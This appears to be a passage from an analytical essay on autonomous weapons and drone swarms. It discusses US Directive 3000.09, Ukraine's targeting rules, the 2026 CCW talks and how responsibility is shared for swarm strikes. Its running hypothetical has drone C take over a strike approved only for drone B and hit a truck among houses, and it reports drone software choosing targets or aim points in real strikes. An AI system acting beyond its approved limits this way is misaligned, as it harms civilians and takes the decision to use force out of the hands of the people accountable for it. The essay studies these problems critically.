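A designer can guard against such changes by attaching conditions to the approval, such as "before 13:15, with a warhead no larger than B's, and with no building within 100 metres". C would then be ineligible to bid. However, the group will also let some legitimate targets escape, including this truck once it was back on an empty road. The drones can check the conditions only as well as their sensors and maps allow.

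### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The latest published version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit people's ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text has been found.

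Under the 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The 2012 version already had this wording. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, considers the phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous. "Appropriate" can mean approving each target in one case and only setting limits in another.

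An autonomous weapon is defined as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once a person has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not.

By this distinction, a group of drones is still semi-autonomous when the pilot selects the convoy of three trucks, even if A, B and C divide the trucks among themselves and choose when to fire. It is autonomous if she orders them to destroy any ammunition truck in area 2. The auction could be identical in both cases. C's attack in the village would also count as semi-autonomous, because the pilot had selected the truck, so the category is a poor guide to the danger to civilians.

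Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval either. The deputy secretary can waive the requirement for urgent military need.

The directive has no separate rule for machines that lose communications. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failure. A weapon must also stay within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator.

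C can't ask for input with the pilot's link cut, so it would have to break off if it were outside its limits. But if the only limits are area 2 and a deadline of 13:30, C is within both when it attacks in the village. The rule helps only if someone has set limits that also cover the surroundings.

Until 2023, US policy explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets after losing communications. The current definitions still have much of that effect because a weapon intended to do this would count as autonomous and normally need senior approval.

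The directive never mentions swarms, although it requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers can't expect to find every case, and the directive doesn't require them to. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

Military thinking may be moving towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision's chapter on the future describes AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The two accounts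 can both be true because the official described current systems and the chapter concerns future ones.

### Ukraine's rule and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

Ukraine's stated policy is stricter. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. The article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The word "interception" may suggest that the rules cover only some operations, but the article doesn't explain how the two claims fit together.

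Ukraine's practice doesn't always fit the rule easily. McAuliffe describes in Salon how, in November 2025, software guided a Ukrainian drone into a probable Russian tank after the drone's operator had lost contact. The operator had already selected the target, so a person had made every decision except whether to call off the attack at the end. But in July 2026, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chose its own targets without a radio link to a pilot. He gave no date for its use and said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone.

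A drone engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has also described an attack near Bakhmut about two years ago in which ten quadcopters operated without any link. He told New Scientist that people who later inspected the site found that the drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. According to UNITED24 Media, his statements are the only evidence of such killings. McAuliffe notes that, according to some reports, the drones were following a program set before launch, so it's uncertain whether they selected the targets themselves.

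People and software divided the decisions differently in a July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone hit a petrol station and killed three civilians. According to Salon, people selected the station as the target area, and software on the drone picked the final aim point. If that is right, the software decided whether to hit, for example, a pump, a building or a parked car.

The aim point can determine who dies, but the main legal questions are whether the station was a military objective and how much civilian harm the attackers expected. The people who selected the station had to answer those questions, whatever the software did afterwards.

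The evidence for this division of work is thin. McAuliffe covers the strike in a few sentences and doesn't identify the drone, cite a source or explain how anyone learned what its software did. Footage of the impact couldn't show whether a human pilot or a program was steering, because either could steer to the same point. Flight records or software recovered from the wreckage would be much better evidence.

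The strike also shows how far ideas of human control can differ. According to McAuliffe, Russian officials take human control to mean the ability to alter or deactivate a system or to set limits such as the types of target, and don't insist that a person verify each target. Choosing the station could meet that standard, but Ukraine's rule would also require a person to verify what the drone was about to hit.

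Verification may achieve less than expected. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators come under pressure to defer to the AI. His claim goes too far, since an operator with a minute to study one image can still reject the AI's proposal. His objection is stronger when a supervisor has only seconds for each proposal.

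### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

Its seventh review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude by the end of 2026.

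Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

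The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would probably affect armed swarms most, because nobody can predict which member will attack what. However, a swarm whose members act unpredictably can still reliably stay inside a boundary and attack only tanks. The experts would have to decide which kind of predictability counts. They might also have to decide whether reassigning a target within a swarm counts as selecting a new one.

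### Can a group spread a decision until nobody made it?

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that delegates to the early talks had discussed swarms only marginally by 2020, although the chair of a 2016 meeting had already written in a summary that it was "unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained" over them. Weak control also raises the worry that a group of machines could spread a decision so widely that nobody can be held responsible for it.

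C's attack in the village shows why. C attacked because it won an auction, and it won because B had crashed and A's bid was lower. The programmers wrote a general bidding rule without knowing about the village. The pilot approved a strike by B on an empty road, and her commander ordered only that the convoy be stopped. These people all contributed to the result, but none decided to attack a truck among houses.

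The causes would be even harder to trace with a swarm, because there are no bids to examine. The drone that attacked may have been near the truck only because of how its neighbours had just moved. If investigators repeated the flight in slightly different wind, a different drone might attack a different vehicle.

Critics of this argument reply that people chose the procedure as well as the goal. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate command (the orders people give), control (the architecture that distributes tasks within the swarm) and coordination (the method by which the members carry them out). Control and coordination are relationships between machines, but people design them and choose to use them. They conclude that interaction between machines may end human control in some circumstances but doesn't inevitably do so.

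It also says that controlling a swarm's members individually is impossible and counterproductive, so people must increasingly direct the swarm as a whole. "Impossible" is too strong, since OFFSET's commanders sometimes picked single quadcopters, though this added to their workload. The conclusion still supports the reply, because if people can direct only the whole group, they are responsible for deciding before launch whether its possible behaviour is acceptable. The US directive similarly places duties of care on those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon.

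Who should answer for C's attack depends on what people had arranged before the link failed:

- If the approval was for B alone and the software let C take over anyway, the people who built, tested and approved the software should answer for it.
- If the pilot knew that any drone could take over until 13:30, she accepted the possibility of a later strike with a larger warhead and should have considered where the truck would be.
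- If nobody had told her that the group could reassign targets without a link, the fault lies mainly with those who trained her and put her in charge of it.

In each version, investigators can name the people who should answer if they have records of the approval, the auction and the training. The reply therefore works well for a collaborative group. With a swarm, investigators may never learn why one drone attacked, but they can still ask whether it was reasonable to launch an unpredictable weapon near a village.

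The argument about spreading decisions is stronger when applied to punishment. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a pilot who reasonably expected B to hit a truck on an empty road had neither. The programmers, the testers and the commander may each have been a little careless without committing a crime. The state could then owe the victims compensation even though no court could convict anyone. The same can happen when a large human organisation makes a mistake, but an auction adds one more step at which no person looks at the target.

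Rules that apply to one weapon at a time can make this worse. One drone may find the truck, and a second may strike it after winning the auction. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. A review of the whole chain would be more likely to reveal that C could take over a strike planned for B.

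Holding designers responsible also works only if they accept that responsibility during design. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 US Government Accountability Office survey of ten officials about ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But without monitoring, investigators might have no record of the auction that sent C to the village.

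An armed force could make it clearer who answers for the result by naming one officer before each launch to approve what the group may change on its own. In the ammunition truck example, that officer would have to decide whether C may take over B's target and, if so, what C must check before it attacks.
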